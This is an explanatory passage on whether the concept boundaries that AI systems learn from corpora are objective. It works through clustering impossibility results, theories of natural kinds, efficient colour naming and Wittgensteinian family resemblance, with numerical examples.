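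Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* measures resemblance as the number of properties two things share divided by the number that at least one of them has. For any two of the three birds, this is 2 / (2 + 2 + 2), or one third. Blumson also shows that this equality doesn't depend on treating properties as lists of objects. There are 64 different predicates for the number a die shows. A two and a four are both even, and a two and a five both satisfy "two or five". Any two different numbers share 16 predicates.

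The natural reaction is to deny that "two or five" is a real property. The philosopher David Armstrong held that there are no negative properties like "not red" and no disjunctive ones like "red or square", but that there are conjunctive ones like "red and square" if something is both. Blumson, following an argument by John Bacon, replies that this leaves too few properties. Suppose an object is red and square. "Red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and square", which joins two properties with "or", so Armstrong's ban excludes "red" too. The same argument works for any two properties of one object, so no object could have more than one. Two objects that differed at all would then have nothing in common.

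Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties but weight them differently. If the group containing just the two swans counts five times as much as any other, the resemblance between the swans rises to 6/10 and that between either swan and the duckling falls to 2/10. If the group containing just swan 2 and the duckling got the extra weight instead, those two would be the most alike. The distance formula Otsuka sets out already includes such weights, the wᵢ. A designer who leaves an attribute out of an embedding in effect gives it a weight of zero.

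### Kleinberg's theorem

The labels in a corpus reflect human customs, so someone looking for objective boundaries might prefer to do without them. Clustering methods group items using only the distances between them. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can satisfy all three of these conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the clusters, so it makes no difference whether the distances are in metres or feet.
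- Richness: for every way of dividing the items into clusters, there are some distances that would lead the method to produce it.
- Consistency: the clusters don't change if items in the same cluster move closer together and items in different clusters move further apart.

Three points on a line are enough to show the conflict. By richness, the method must leave all three points separate in some layout, say 0, 5 and 10, and join only the first two in another, say 0, 1 and 10. Multiplying the second layout by five gives 0, 5 and 50, and by scale invariance the method must still join the first two points. But moving the last point of the first layout from 10 to 50 also gives 0, 5 and 50. The three points were separate clusters in that layout and the move brings none of them closer together, so by consistency the method must keep them separate, which contradicts the previous result.

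Choosing other layouts doesn't help, because enlarging the second layout enough always makes each of its distances at least as large as the corresponding distance in the first.

A method can satisfy any two of the three conditions. For example, a method that repeatedly joins the two nearest groups violates a different condition depending on its stopping rule. If it never joins groups more than 3 units apart, it joins the first two points in 0, 1, 10 but not in 0, 5, 50, which violates scale invariance. If it always stops at two clusters, it violates richness. If it stops when the nearest groups are further apart than 40% of the greatest distance between any two points, it separates all three points in 0, 5, 10 but joins the first two when the third moves to 20. *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* uses a similar example to show that this rule violates consistency.

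### A weaker consistency condition

Ackerman and Ben-David argue in *Measures of Clustering Quality* that the consistency condition is too strong. Pulling clusters apart shouldn't make them worse, but it may make another division of the items even better.

For example, if eight points lie in pairs at 0 and 1, 10 and 11, 20 and 21, and 30 and 31, four clusters of two seem right. If the last four points then move 100 units to the right, the four pairs are as tight as before, but two clusters of four look more natural. Under Kleinberg's condition, a method that chose the four pairs before the move must choose them again after it. *Clustering Redemption* makes a related criticism, and adds that the problem can arise even when the original clusters are very distinct.

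Ackerman and Ben-David set conditions on measures of how good a clustering is, instead of on methods that return a single clustering. In their version of consistency, moving points in the same cluster closer together and points in different clusters further apart must not lower that clustering's score, though another clustering may then score higher. They prove that a measure can satisfy this condition along with scale invariance and a version of richness.

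One such measure is Relative Margin. It takes one point from each cluster as a centre and divides every other point's distance to the nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest. The score is the average of these ratios, using whichever centres make it lowest, and a lower score is better. On the eight points, the four pairs score about 0.10 both before and after the move, while the two larger clusters improve from about 0.34 to 0.06.

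So the theorem doesn't show that the idea of a good clustering is incoherent, but the weaker conditions don't select a single clustering. Ackerman and Ben-David describe another measure that satisfies them, Weakest Link, which divides the largest gap that has to be crossed within a cluster by the smallest distance between clusters. A lower value is again better.

Weakest Link and Relative Margin both meet all the conditions, yet they can put the boundary in different places on the same data. In one example, there are points at every whole number from 0 to 9 and one more at 11. Lower scores are better on both measures. Under Weakest Link, separating the point at 11 from the rest scores 0.5, while cutting between 4 and 5 scores 2. Under Relative Margin, the cut between 4 and 5 is slightly better, with a score of about 0.35 compared with 0.39.

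### From needing a bias to being arbitrary

The counting argument and Watanabe's theorem treat all the candidates alike, and richness requires a clustering method to be able to return any partition at all. The results show that a learner needs some bias. They don't show that all biases are equally good. (The same is true of a similar impossibility result about separating the factors that vary in a dataset without labels.)

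Giving every concept equal weight isn't a neutral starting point either. In the tennis example, it leaves the learner guessing about every kind of day it hasn't seen. If the real rule is "warm days", the restricted learner can find it from a few well-chosen examples, but if the rule is "sunny or warm", it never will, and it will eventually meet a day that doesn't fit any of its concepts. So biases can be better or worse for a given task, and experience can reveal some of the difference.

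The sceptic can object that we learn this from experience only for cases someone has checked, since "green" and "grue" have passed all the same tests so far. That is true, but the problem applies to every prediction about the unobserved, such as that bread will still be nourishing tomorrow, and not just to concept boundaries. It would also undermine the argument from differing data, whose first premise generalises from the systems researchers have examined to others they haven't. Anyone who accepts that generalisation already treats some biases as better than others.

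A more practical way to rank clusterings is by purpose. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that nobody can evaluate a clustering without knowing why the user wants it and what they will do with it. They recommend sorting clustering problems by use and giving up the search for a method that is best for every use. Li (2022), in *Clustering Nature at Its Joints*, a thesis on whether clustering algorithms could find natural kinds, gives an example. Runners have a reason to group songs by tempo, and young pianists who can only play in easy keys have a reason to group them by key. Neither grouping is arbitrary, though the runners and pianists wouldn't have much use for each other's.

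This advice is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because its developers don't know who will use its concepts or for what. The same model may have to answer both the runner and the pianist. It can perhaps represent tempo and key separately and let the question determine which matters. But people use a word like "cup" for many purposes, so there may be no single use by which to judge where its boundary should be.

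Even a definite purpose may not fully determine a boundary. If a café needs to tell cups from bowls and owns only vessels like those in corpus A, cuts at 1.33 and 1.5 work equally well. The choice between them is arbitrary until the café buys a vessel with a ratio of 1.4.

The sceptic's best remaining point is about where the ranking of biases comes from. Goodman thought the weights on properties reflect how important those properties are to people. The philosopher David Lewis thought they reflect how natural the properties are, which depends on what the world is like. Blumson proposes formal constraints on the weights, such as a rule that "red or green" can't count for more than "red", but they are compatible with both views. If Goodman is right, a learner with different interests could weight the properties differently without being wrong about the world, whereas if Lewis is right, its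 weights could be wrong.

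## What would make a boundary objective

If Lewis was right that the world makes some properties matter more than others, a learner's boundaries can be wrong even when they fit all its data and suit its interests. Philosophers usually appeal to natural kinds to explain what could make them wrong, but they disagree about what a natural kind is, and the strictest definition excludes nearly every concept that an AI system learns. Researchers who study colour words have suggested judging a set of boundaries by how well it serves communication.

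### Shared essences

Essentialists hold that the members of a natural kind share an essence, a property or set of properties that only they have. The chemical elements are the clearest case. Every chlorine atom has 17 protons and every argon atom has 18. Chemists discovered this boundary rather than choosing it. Bird and Tobin (2022) point out in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Natural Kinds* that no nucleus can have between 17 and 18 protons, so no atom is a borderline case between the two elements.

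A classifier can get such a boundary wrong by relying on the wrong property. Argon atoms are usually heavier than chlorine atoms, so a system might learn to tell them apart by mass. But about a quarter of chlorine atoms have a mass number of 37, and a few argon atoms have a mass number of 36, so any mass cutoff misclassifies some atoms. The system would be mistaken to give mass so much weight even if doing so suited all its users.

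People's words can mislead in the same way. The word "jade" refers to two different minerals, so anyone who thinks jade is a single mineral is wrong, however many jewellers agree with them.

Members of a natural kind should support predictions as well as share a property. Someone who learns that a gas is chlorine, for example, can predict its boiling point and how it will react with sodium. The philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that white objects don't form a natural kind, and Bird and Tobin say the same of objects with a mass of one kilogram. That category has a sharp boundary, but knowing that an object weighs a kilogram lets us predict very little else about it.

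Biological species are a hard case. Knowing that an animal is a tiger lets us predict a lot about it, and people long regarded species as the best examples of natural kinds. But one species turns into two through intermediate populations, and some essentialists, such as Brian Ellis, don't allow smooth transitions between natural kinds. They argue that if two kinds shade into each other, the boundary between them must be one that people drew, not one that exists in nature. On that view, species aren't natural kinds, and "cup", "vehicle" and "medical advice" are even less likely to qualify.

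### Clusters with a cause

The philosopher Richard Boyd thought this demand for sharp boundaries was a mistake. His paper *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) starts from a problem in John Locke's philosophy. Locke held that nature makes things similar and different, but that sorting them into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". Suppose every sample of some substance tested so far has dissolved in acid because of its microscopic structure. This is a reason to expect the next sample to dissolve only if there is reason to think it has a similar structure. If people had drawn the category's boundary arbitrarily, there would be no such reason, and chemistry would be guesswork.

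Boyd concludes that because chemistry isn't guesswork, the categories people use for prediction and explanation have to fit the causal structure of the world, though other categories don't have to. He expects the definition of "gene" to contain very little convention and the definition of "fish fork" to be largely arbitrary. The definition of being legally married in New York State is a mixture, since it involves consent, which matters in psychological explanations, and a properly ordained member of the clergy, which is mostly a matter of convention.

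Many of the categories that do support prediction are what Boyd calls homeostatic property clusters. Such a kind has two parts:

- a set of properties that often occur together, though a member may lack some of them
- one or more mechanisms that cause the properties to occur together

For example, members of a bird species tend to share plumage, song and nesting habits, partly because they interbreed. Scientists have to find out which properties and mechanisms count, and how much. The idea of kinds as clusters is older than Boyd. *William Whewell, Cluster Theorist of Kinds* (2023) traces it to the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell.

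Boyd's account explains how a kind can be real and still have vague boundaries. For example, a mainland bird might have five typical traits, while an island population has only three of them because it rarely mates with the mainland birds any more. A classifier that requires three traits for membership includes the islanders, and one that requires four excludes them. On Boyd's account, there may be no fact about which is right. But a third classifier, which groups half of the mainland birds with ducks, is wrong, because no mechanism unites the members of that group and people who used the classifier would make bad predictions.

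The blur is a fact about the birds, because new species arise through intermediate populations. Boyd therefore argues that a more precise definition would be worse science, since it would hide the variation that evolution depends on. If he is right, two well-trained systems could disagree about borderline cases even though both had learned a real kind. This weakens the third step of the argument from differing data, the claim that such disagreement shows that nothing beyond the corpus fixes the boundary.

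Boyd was replying to Ian Hacking, who thought that only kinds with strict definitions in terms of natural properties should count as natural. Hacking held that, for looser clusters, "what puts things into a family is not nature but people in concert". That may be true of some clusters, but interbreeding would keep a bird species' traits together even if nobody had ever classified birds.

Hacking's worry about categories of people is harder to answer. People who learn how others classify them may change how they see themselves and how they behave, so the classification partly creates the differences it is supposed to describe. Boyd accepts this, but says that classifying affects the world only through ordinary causes. Bird and Tobin mention that believing there will be a run on a bank can cause one. Once customers are queuing to take out their money, the run is real, even though a belief caused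 it.

Boyd's account still faces the problem of how to choose the mechanism. Interbreeding can't unite organisms that reproduce without mating, and Boyd applies it only to species that reproduce sexually. A mechanism can also operate at several levels at once. Birds, for example, exchange genes most often within a local flock, less often within a region and least often across a whole species. The typical proportions, handles and rims of cups plausibly go together because people want to drink hot liquids without burning themselves. That is a causal mechanism of a sort, but it comes from a human purpose. If the choice of mechanism depends on what people want to explain or do, more than one choice may be correct.

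### Several correct classifications

John Dupré accepts this consequence. In his view, which he calls promiscuous realism, there are countless ways to divide the world into kinds, and many are equally legitimate. Gardeners and florists include calla lilies and canna lilies among the lilies, but botanists don't put either in the genus *Lilium*. Dupré thinks both classifications are correct for their purposes. He also thinks biologists have several legitimate ways of dividing organisms into species.

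This differs from conventionalism, the view that no classification, including a scientific one, has any special claim to reflect nature. Dupré thinks many classifications reflect nature. The florist and the botanist both respond to real similarities between plants, and either could make a mistake, for example by labelling a tulip a lily.

Other pluralists put even more weight on people's aims. Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon judge a scientific classification partly by whether it serves the aims its users had in making it. In *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, Brigandt argues that philosophers should study every kind together with the aims people have in referring to it. These aims can be environmental, ethical or political as well as scientific. Hacking came to doubt the notion of a natural kind. He accepted that some classifications are more natural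 than others but did not think the natural ones form a definite class. According to Ludwig (2023), a growing number of philosophers want to discuss scientific classification without mentioning natural kinds.

Even if we give up the notion, some categories are still better than others, as Hacking's own comparison of child abuse with satanic ritual abuse, recounted by Bird and Tobin, shows. The category of child abuse is contingent in the sense that it originated in discussions among paediatricians in Denver in 1961, but investigators found real children who fitted it. After several reports of satanic ritual abuse in Great Britain in the 1990s, an exhaustive investigation found no evidence for any of the charges. People with a serious aim created both categories, but only the first turned out to have real cases. The comparison doesn't settle where the boundary of child abuse should be, though,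 since two countries could agree that the category is real but disagree about whether it includes smacking.

Pluralism can also seem too permissive, since someone could probably invent an aim to suit almost any division. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, would limit this by proposing that natural kinds are the categories that would serve both us and agents with a wide range of other aims and abilities. She argues that such categories exist because features cluster in individual things and because the same things play many roles. For instance, a cook, a firefighter and a chemist want different things from liquids, but all have reason to distinguish water from petrol.

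Naturalness in this sense could come in degrees, and Franklin-Hall grants that the range of agents is ultimately relative to us. Her proposal could still help with general-purpose language models, whose developers can't foresee every use. The runner and the pianist from the previous section group songs differently, but both need a model that can tell a song from a podcast. A developer could reasonably prioritize divisions that matter to many kinds of user.

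### Can clustering algorithms find natural kinds?

If the members of a kind resemble one another in many ways, an algorithm that groups similar items might find natural kinds without human labels. David Watson defended a claim like this in 2023, and Tom Sterkenburg criticised it. *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema, 2024) reconstructs their exchange.

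Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds "via clustering algorithms, or something very much like them". One of his examples is *k*-means, which takes a number *k* from the user and looks for *k* central points such that each item lies close to one of them. Another is hierarchical clustering, which can repeatedly divide the data into smaller groups. Watson shares some of the pluralists' attitude, since he thinks a coarse division and a fine one can each be the right answer to a different question. He doesn't claim that natural kinds simply are whatever an ideal clustering algorithm would find.

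Sterkenburg objected that a clustering algorithm needs a measure of distance before it can start, and he thinks choosing a suitable one is the main work of drawing the boundaries. With a measure that counted only mass, for example, no algorithm could separate chlorine atoms from argon atoms. He also objected that clustering has no clear criterion of success, so success can't be guaranteed. Developers can test an ordinary classifier against correct labels, but clustering has no such labels, and Kleinberg's theorem seems to rule out an ideal method. Even the weaker conditions that Ackerman and Ben-David proposed allow measures of clustering quality that disagree.

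As Mollema reports, Watson (2023), in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary*, conceded that some clustering algorithms produce absurd categories, and defended the weaker claim that others identify natural kinds. He also argued that choosing a distance measure is part of the algorithm, because designers of ordinary classifiers have to make similar choices beforehand, and excluding all such choices would leave the idea of an algorithm with little content. As tests of success, he proposed checking whether clusters are stable and whether they generalise to new data.

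These tests are useful, but a cluster can pass both without being a natural kind. Suppose an algorithm groups medical scans by the make of the scanner. The groups will reappear in every resample of the data and fit new scans from the same hospitals, but they will have nothing to do with disease. A better test is whether the groups predict something the algorithm never had access to. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a blog post from HLRS, a supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, quotes Watson's example of checking whether patients in different proposed subtypes of a disease survive for different lengths of time. The post suggests that algorithms only construct clusters, and someone else then has to identify them with kinds.

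Mollema criticizes both Sterkenburg and Watson. He thinks Sterkenburg asks for too much, because an imperfect method can still help scientists approximate natural kinds, and evidence about the world determines what the kinds are. He argues that Watson's phrase "something very much like them" is so vague that almost any mental process could qualify, and that everyday thought mostly doesn't identify natural kinds. People use "water", for example, for various liquids that contain much more than H₂O. Mollema would therefore drop the word "natural" and say only that people identify kinds by something like clustering.

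Mollema's point about water also applies to language models. A model that learns "water" from everyday text may count muddy river water as water but not tea, even when the tea contains more H₂O. Its boundary would then match how people use the word but not the chemical kind.

### Efficient colour words

Colour words are the best-studied example of everyday boundaries that differ between languages. *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space* (Regier, Kay and Khetarpal, 2007) reports that researchers had mostly held one of two views. Some thought that colour categories form around focal colours that are the same for everyone, and others thought that each language's boundaries are set by convention.

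Regier and his colleagues proposed a third view, based on CIELAB, a standard map of colours in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. According to *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, they scored each way of dividing the map by how well it grouped similar colours and separated dissimilar ones. The map has an irregular shape, so some divisions score better than others. The best ones resembled the colour categories of real languages.

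But they considered only systems with up to six colour categories. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, applied the same criterion to larger systems. The results were mixed for seven to ten categories and unsatisfactory for eleven, the number found in most industrialised societies. Jraissati and Douven suggest that other criteria become important as colour vocabularies grow.

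A later theory takes into account a vocabulary's complexity as well as its usefulness. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) scored a vocabulary by its complexity, I(M;W), minus β times its accuracy, I(W;U), a score later used in the container study. They treated a speaker's meaning as a spread of probability over similar colours, because nobody perceives colour with perfect precision.

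Suppose, for example, that people talk equally often about scarlet, crimson, navy and cobalt. Someone who sees scarlet is 60% confident that it is scarlet and 40% confident that it is crimson, and the reverse is true for someone who sees crimson. Navy and cobalt are confused with each other in the same way. Complexity and accuracy are in bits, and a lower score is better.

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | Score at β = 1.1 |
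|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all four colours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One word for scarlet and crimson, one for navy and cobalt | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| One word for scarlet and navy, one for crimson and cobalt | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| A separate word for each colour | 2 | 1.03 | 0.87 |

The second and third vocabularies are equally complex, but the third is almost useless because it separates colours that people can barely tell apart. Using four words adds only 0.03 bits of accuracy for an extra bit of complexity, which is worthwhile only if β is above about 34.

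Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the theory on English and on 110 languages from non-industrialised societies, whose speakers had named 330 colour chips. For each language, they found the value of β at which the language came closest to the best possible score, then measured the remaining shortfall. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), a workshop version of the work, reports an average shortfall of 0.18. The shortfall was 0.70 under an earlier theory, which measured complexity by the number of common colour words. The best value of β was only slightly above 1 for every language, and small differences in it accounted for much of the variation between languages.

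The researchers tested whether almost any sensible set of colour words would score well. They rotated each language's naming system around the circle of hues, one column of chips at a time, to make 39 variants with the same pattern in different places. In 93% of the languages, the real system achieved a better trade-off than every variant.

This is a stronger test than the random scrambling of Dutch and French container names, because the alternatives include shifts of a single column. For most languages, even a small shift made things worse. But rotation moves all the boundaries together, so it doesn't show what would happen if only the line between blue and green moved.

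The theory also explains why an efficient system can have blurred boundaries. In the best systems, the probability that a speaker uses a word is proportional to the word's overall frequency times exp(−β · D), where D is the gap between the speaker's meaning and what a listener would take the word to mean. Suppose "blue" and "green" are equally common and a turquoise chip has a D of 0.5 for "blue" and 1.0 for "green". At β = 1.1, speakers should call it blue about 63% of the time. At β = 10, the figure would be over 99%, but no language in the study had a β close to 10. So disagreement among speakers about turquoise isn't a sign that their language has a badly placed boundary.

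One weakness of the study is how it estimates people's needs. Its calculation depends on how often people want to talk about each colour, which the researchers estimated from the naming data and assumed was the same everywhere. They checked the estimate on languages they had not used to make it, which guards against overfitting but not against differences between cultures. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) argues that both how colours look and what people need to say about them shape colour vocabularies. If those needs differ between cultures, the most efficient boundaries probably differ too.

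Efficient boundaries can arise without anyone aiming for them. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023), neural networks that learned colour words from earlier networks and used them to communicate developed efficient colour naming systems similar to human ones.

Efficiency has a more basic limit as a standard of correctness, because it applies to a whole vocabulary, not to a single use of a word. Suppose somebody proved that English would be slightly more efficient if "green" covered one more column of color chips. Anyone who started using the word that way would confuse other English speakers and, by their usage, would be calling some blue things green. The discovery would give everyone a reason to change together, but it wouldn't show that speakers had been wrong about which things were green.

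Usage doesn't always provide an answer either. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports how the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, named coloured tiles. Speakers left many tiles unnamed and agreed little about what to call most of the others, so most tiles had no settled name that a speaker could get wrong. The categories familiar from other languages appeared only when the researchers analysed patterns across individuals.

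### When one corpus is better than another

The argument from differing data assumes that there is no reason to prefer one corpus to another. Each of the four standards gives a reason to prefer some corpora, but also leaves some choices open.

| Standard | One corpus is better than another if | It doesn't decide between |
|---|---|---|
| Shared essence | its labels follow the essence, as a laboratory's mineral labels do and a jeweller's may not | corpora for concepts without an essence, such as "cup" |
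| Property cluster with a cause | it captures the properties that a mechanism keeps together | corpora that differ only over cases like the island birds |
| Pluralism | it suits a particular aim better | corpora made for different aims, such as a florist's and a botanist's |
| Efficiency | its naming system offers a better trade-off for the people who will use it | systems that are about equally efficient, such as Dutch and French names for containers |

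The premise is false by all four standards if it means that all corpora are equally good for every concept. A larger corpus isn't always better. A million more jewellers' labels wouldn't help a system separate the two minerals called jade, but a few hundred laboratory analyses might.

The standard depends on the concept. Hampton distinguishes concepts whose standard is expert knowledge, a community's usage or one person's experience. For a concept like chlorine, speakers defer to experts, so a corpus is better if it reflects what the experts have found. For "cup", a corpus is better if it reflects how the relevant community talks, and an unrepresentative sample can give the wrong boundary. If the question is which foods taste good to a particular person, that person's reports are better evidence than any amount of other people's text.

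The sceptic could reply that deferring to experts is only a custom. English speakers now let biologists decide whether a whale is a fish, but a community of sailors might use "fish" for anything that lives in the sea and has fins. On Dupré's view, the sailors' category could be legitimate. They would be wrong only if they expected whales to have gills. So a community has some freedom to choose which kind its word stands for, but it can't choose what follows from belonging to that kind.

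We can infer far less about an object from its being a cup. If the people behind corpus A call the vessel at 1.7 a bowl and the people behind corpus B call it a cup, both groups can drink soup from it, and neither has to make a false prediction. A system that serves only one group should follow that group's usage, but if it serves both, none of the four standards clearly favours either boundary.

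## Family resemblance: concepts without a common feature

English speakers can tell most cups from most bowls without knowing any feature that all cups and no bowls have. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that many everyday concepts work like this. His *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) explains how a concept can be useful even if its instances share no single feature and nobody has drawn its boundary.

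### Wittgenstein on games

Wittgenstein's main example is the concept of a game. He tells his readers to look at actual games rather than assume that they must all share something because they have the same name. Card games resemble board games in many ways, but they lack some features of board games and have others of their own. Many games involve competition, but someone playing patience has no opponent, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of very different kinds. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has few of the other features typical of games.

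In Wittgenstein's view, a network of overlapping similarities connects games. He calls these similarities family resemblances, because relatives may resemble one another in build, eye colour or temperament without all sharing any one of these traits. He also compares a concept to a thread, which is strong because its fibres overlap, even though no single fibre runs its whole length.

Wittgenstein says it is playing with words to claim that games have a common feature because each has at least one property from a long list. One might as well say that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres.

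Wittgenstein also denies that "game" has a hidden boundary of the kind that the epistemic theory of vagueness assumes. He says people don't know the boundary because nobody has drawn one. They can draw one "for a special purpose". A gambling regulator, for example, might do so to decide which games need a licence. But the word was usable before that, just as people could measure distances in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres. The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to an area and said that an area with vague boundaries isn't an area. Wittgenstein answers that it makes sense to point across a city square and tell someone to stand roughly there.

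If Wittgenstein is right, "game" has no boundary to find, so two systems that draw different boundaries around it don't disagree about where the boundary is. Both may still be responding to real similarities, and the philosopher Renford Bambrough thought this was enough to justify using a word. Prien (2004) explains in *Family Resemblances* that realists and nominalists had agreed that only a shared property could objectively justify applying one word to many things, though only realists thought there was such a property. Bambrough took Wittgenstein to show that a network of similarities could provide the justification instead. Critics say Bambrough overgeneralised, but Hommen defends his approach as viable despite its shortcomings.

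### Counting shared features

Wittgenstein gave examples of family resemblance but no measurements. The psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for it in six everyday categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They took 20 items from each category that other people had already rated for typicality, or how well each item fitted their idea of the category.

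1. For each item, 20 students spent a minute and a half listing its features, such as "has legs" or "you drive it".
2. Two judges deleted features that were clearly false. If students had listed a feature for one item and it was clearly true of another in the same category, the judges credited the second item with it too.
3. Each feature received a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20.
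4. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its features.

An item with three features, shared by 15, 8 and 1 of the items, would therefore score 24. In every category, the items with the highest scores tended to be the most typical. The correlation between the two rankings went from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 is a perfect match.

Of the six categories Rosch and Mervis studied, four had only one feature that applied to all 20 items, and two had none. Some of these features, such as "you eat it" for fruit, also applied to many things outside the category. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 features in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people insist on a feature common to all members because they are thinking of typical ones.

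These results don't rule out a common feature. Students writing quickly may list obvious features and miss subtler ones. Rosch and Mervis also found that typicality varied in much the same way within categories such as chairs, cars and lamps, where the pictures in each category did have many features in common.

Typicality isn't the same as membership either, since a penguin is an atypical bird but definitely a bird. *Natural categories* (1978) comes closer to measuring boundaries. In two sessions, thirty students judged whether items belonged to categories, across 540 item-category pairs. They agreed with one another and gave the same answers in both sessions on clear cases, such as whether a chair or a cucumber is furniture. They disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers about these between sessions. The lift that divided Hampton's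 participants was the least typical of Rosch and Mervis's 20 vehicles.

### How a new corpus moves the boundary

A program can use the same idea to classify new items. A prototype model can do this for a single category by accepting any item close enough to the category's average, or prototype:

d(x) = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ t,

where pᵢ is the prototype's value on the i-th feature, t is the greatest distance allowed, and xᵢ and wᵢ are the item's value and the feature's weight, as in the earlier distance formula.

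The prototype and the weights can both be computed from the corpus. If an activity scores 1 for having a feature and 0 for lacking it, the prototype's value for that feature is the proportion of games that have it. One possible weight is the feature's cue validity, which is the number of games with the feature divided by the number of all activities with it. Rosch and Mervis relate cue validity to their own measure.

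In a hypothetical corpus describing ten games and ten other activities, nine of the games and six of the other activities are fun, so fun has a prototype value of 0.9 and a weight of 9/15 = 0.6. Six of the games and four of the other activities are competitive, so competition has a prototype value of 0.6 and a weight of 6/10 = 0.6. A child throwing a ball at a wall is having fun without competing, which gives a distance of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.42. If t is 0.5, the activity counts as a game. The table shows what happens if only the numbers of competitive games and other competitive activities change.

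| What moves | Competitive games | Other competitive activities | Prototype value | Weight | Distance of ball-throwing | Game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.42 | yes |
| Prototype | 9 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | no |
| Weight | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.66 | no |
| Both | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.87 | no |

The weight a system gives to competition can change even when the games in its corpus stay the same. If a new corpus describes walks and concerts where the old one described elections and auctions, competition becomes a surer sign of a game. So a system's boundary for "game" can move because of what its corpus contains about other things.

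An exemplar model stores every example instead of averaging them. It usually makes similarity shrink exponentially with distance, so an item's total similarity to the stored games is

S(x) = Σₑ exp(−d(x, e)),

where the sum runs over every stored game e. Suppose that only competition matters and that its weight is 1. The child's ball-throwing then has a total similarity of 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.37, or about 6.2, to the ten original games. Adding 20 competitive games raises the total to about 13.6, because each new example contributes a little. If the model accepts anything above a fixed total, the new games make ball-throwing more secure as a game. In a prototype model they do the opposite, because the prototype's value for competition rises from 0.6 to 0.87. The same new data can therefore move the boundary in opposite directions, depending on the model's design.

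Designers also have to decide whether to count each kind of game or each mention of one. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* notes that people see both rugs and tables every day but consider tables much more typical furniture, so frequency matters less than features. Rosch and Mervis counted each kind of item once. A program that averages over every mention would give a thousand football reports more weight than one description of the card game patience.

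### Why resemblance needs a limit

Prien uses walking to illustrate a common objection to family resemblance. Walking exercises the body, people do it for recreation and it needn't be useful for anything, so it resembles tennis or ring-a-ring-a-roses, but it isn't a game. The prototype model can't distinguish a country walk from the child's ball-throwing, because both are fun and not competitive. With the original corpus, it classifies both as games. A sceptic can develop this objection into an argument that boundaries are arbitrary.

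1. If family resemblance determines membership, anything that resembles the members of a category belongs to it.
2. Everything resembles everything else in some respect.
3. So resemblance alone would make every category spread to everything.
4. Real categories don't spread like this, so something else must stop them.
5. If only habit or custom stops them, their boundaries are arbitrary.

In the invented example, the threshold t stops the category from spreading, but nothing about games makes 0.5 the right value. Weighting the features avoids the ugly duckling theorem's result that any two things are equally alike, but it doesn't set a threshold.

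*Games and Family Resemblances*, a post on a philosophy forum, suggests a condition without a threshold, which is that every member of a family must be more like some other member than any member is like a non-member. This rules out many badly drawn categories, but a category can meet the condition and still consist of separate clusters. For example, points at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line would pass as a single family even with a non-member at 5.

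Prien thinks the objection rests on a misunderstanding of what similarity does. He reads Wittgenstein as describing how concepts grow over time. People extend a concept when they find something that doesn't fit their existing concepts, and similarity determines which concept they extend. For example, suppose mathematicians once assumed that all numbers could be ordered from smaller to larger. Complex numbers don't fit this assumption, because they have two components and so fill a plane instead of a line. But mathematicians can add and multiply them, which is a reason to extend "number" to them and not some other concept. People have no such need to extend "game" to walks, since they already have a word for walks.

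On this reading, the boundary of "game" is contingent, because it depends on what people came across and which words they had at the time. But it isn't arbitrary, because similarity gave them a reason to extend one concept rather than another. Prien grants that this theory is empirical and could be false.

### Learning by contrast

*Conceptual Development and Dynamic Realism* (Andersen, 2012) describes a different answer to the spreading objection, from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn thought people learn concepts in contrast sets, which are groups of categories whose members they might confuse. In his favourite example, a child learns to tell ducks, geese and swans apart by features that differ between them, such as the length of the neck compared with the head. "Goose" doesn't spread to swans because swans are more like other swans than like geese. Kuhn's account needs no threshold,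 because each bird goes to the category it resembles most.

Kuhn thought this could work only if there was empty space between the categories, with few or no birds halfway between a goose and a swan. If categories merged gradually, people would need definitions to separate them. There can be gaps along many dimensions, and they don't all separate the same groups, so he didn't conclude that the world has only one correct set of divisions.

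Andersen compares this with the view that Rosch and her colleagues took in 1976. They pointed out that features occur together in patterns. For example, feathered creatures are more likely to have wings than furry ones are. People notice some patterns and ignore others, depending on their senses and needs, but they can't create the patterns. If so, a learner has some choice of categories, but the world limits that choice.

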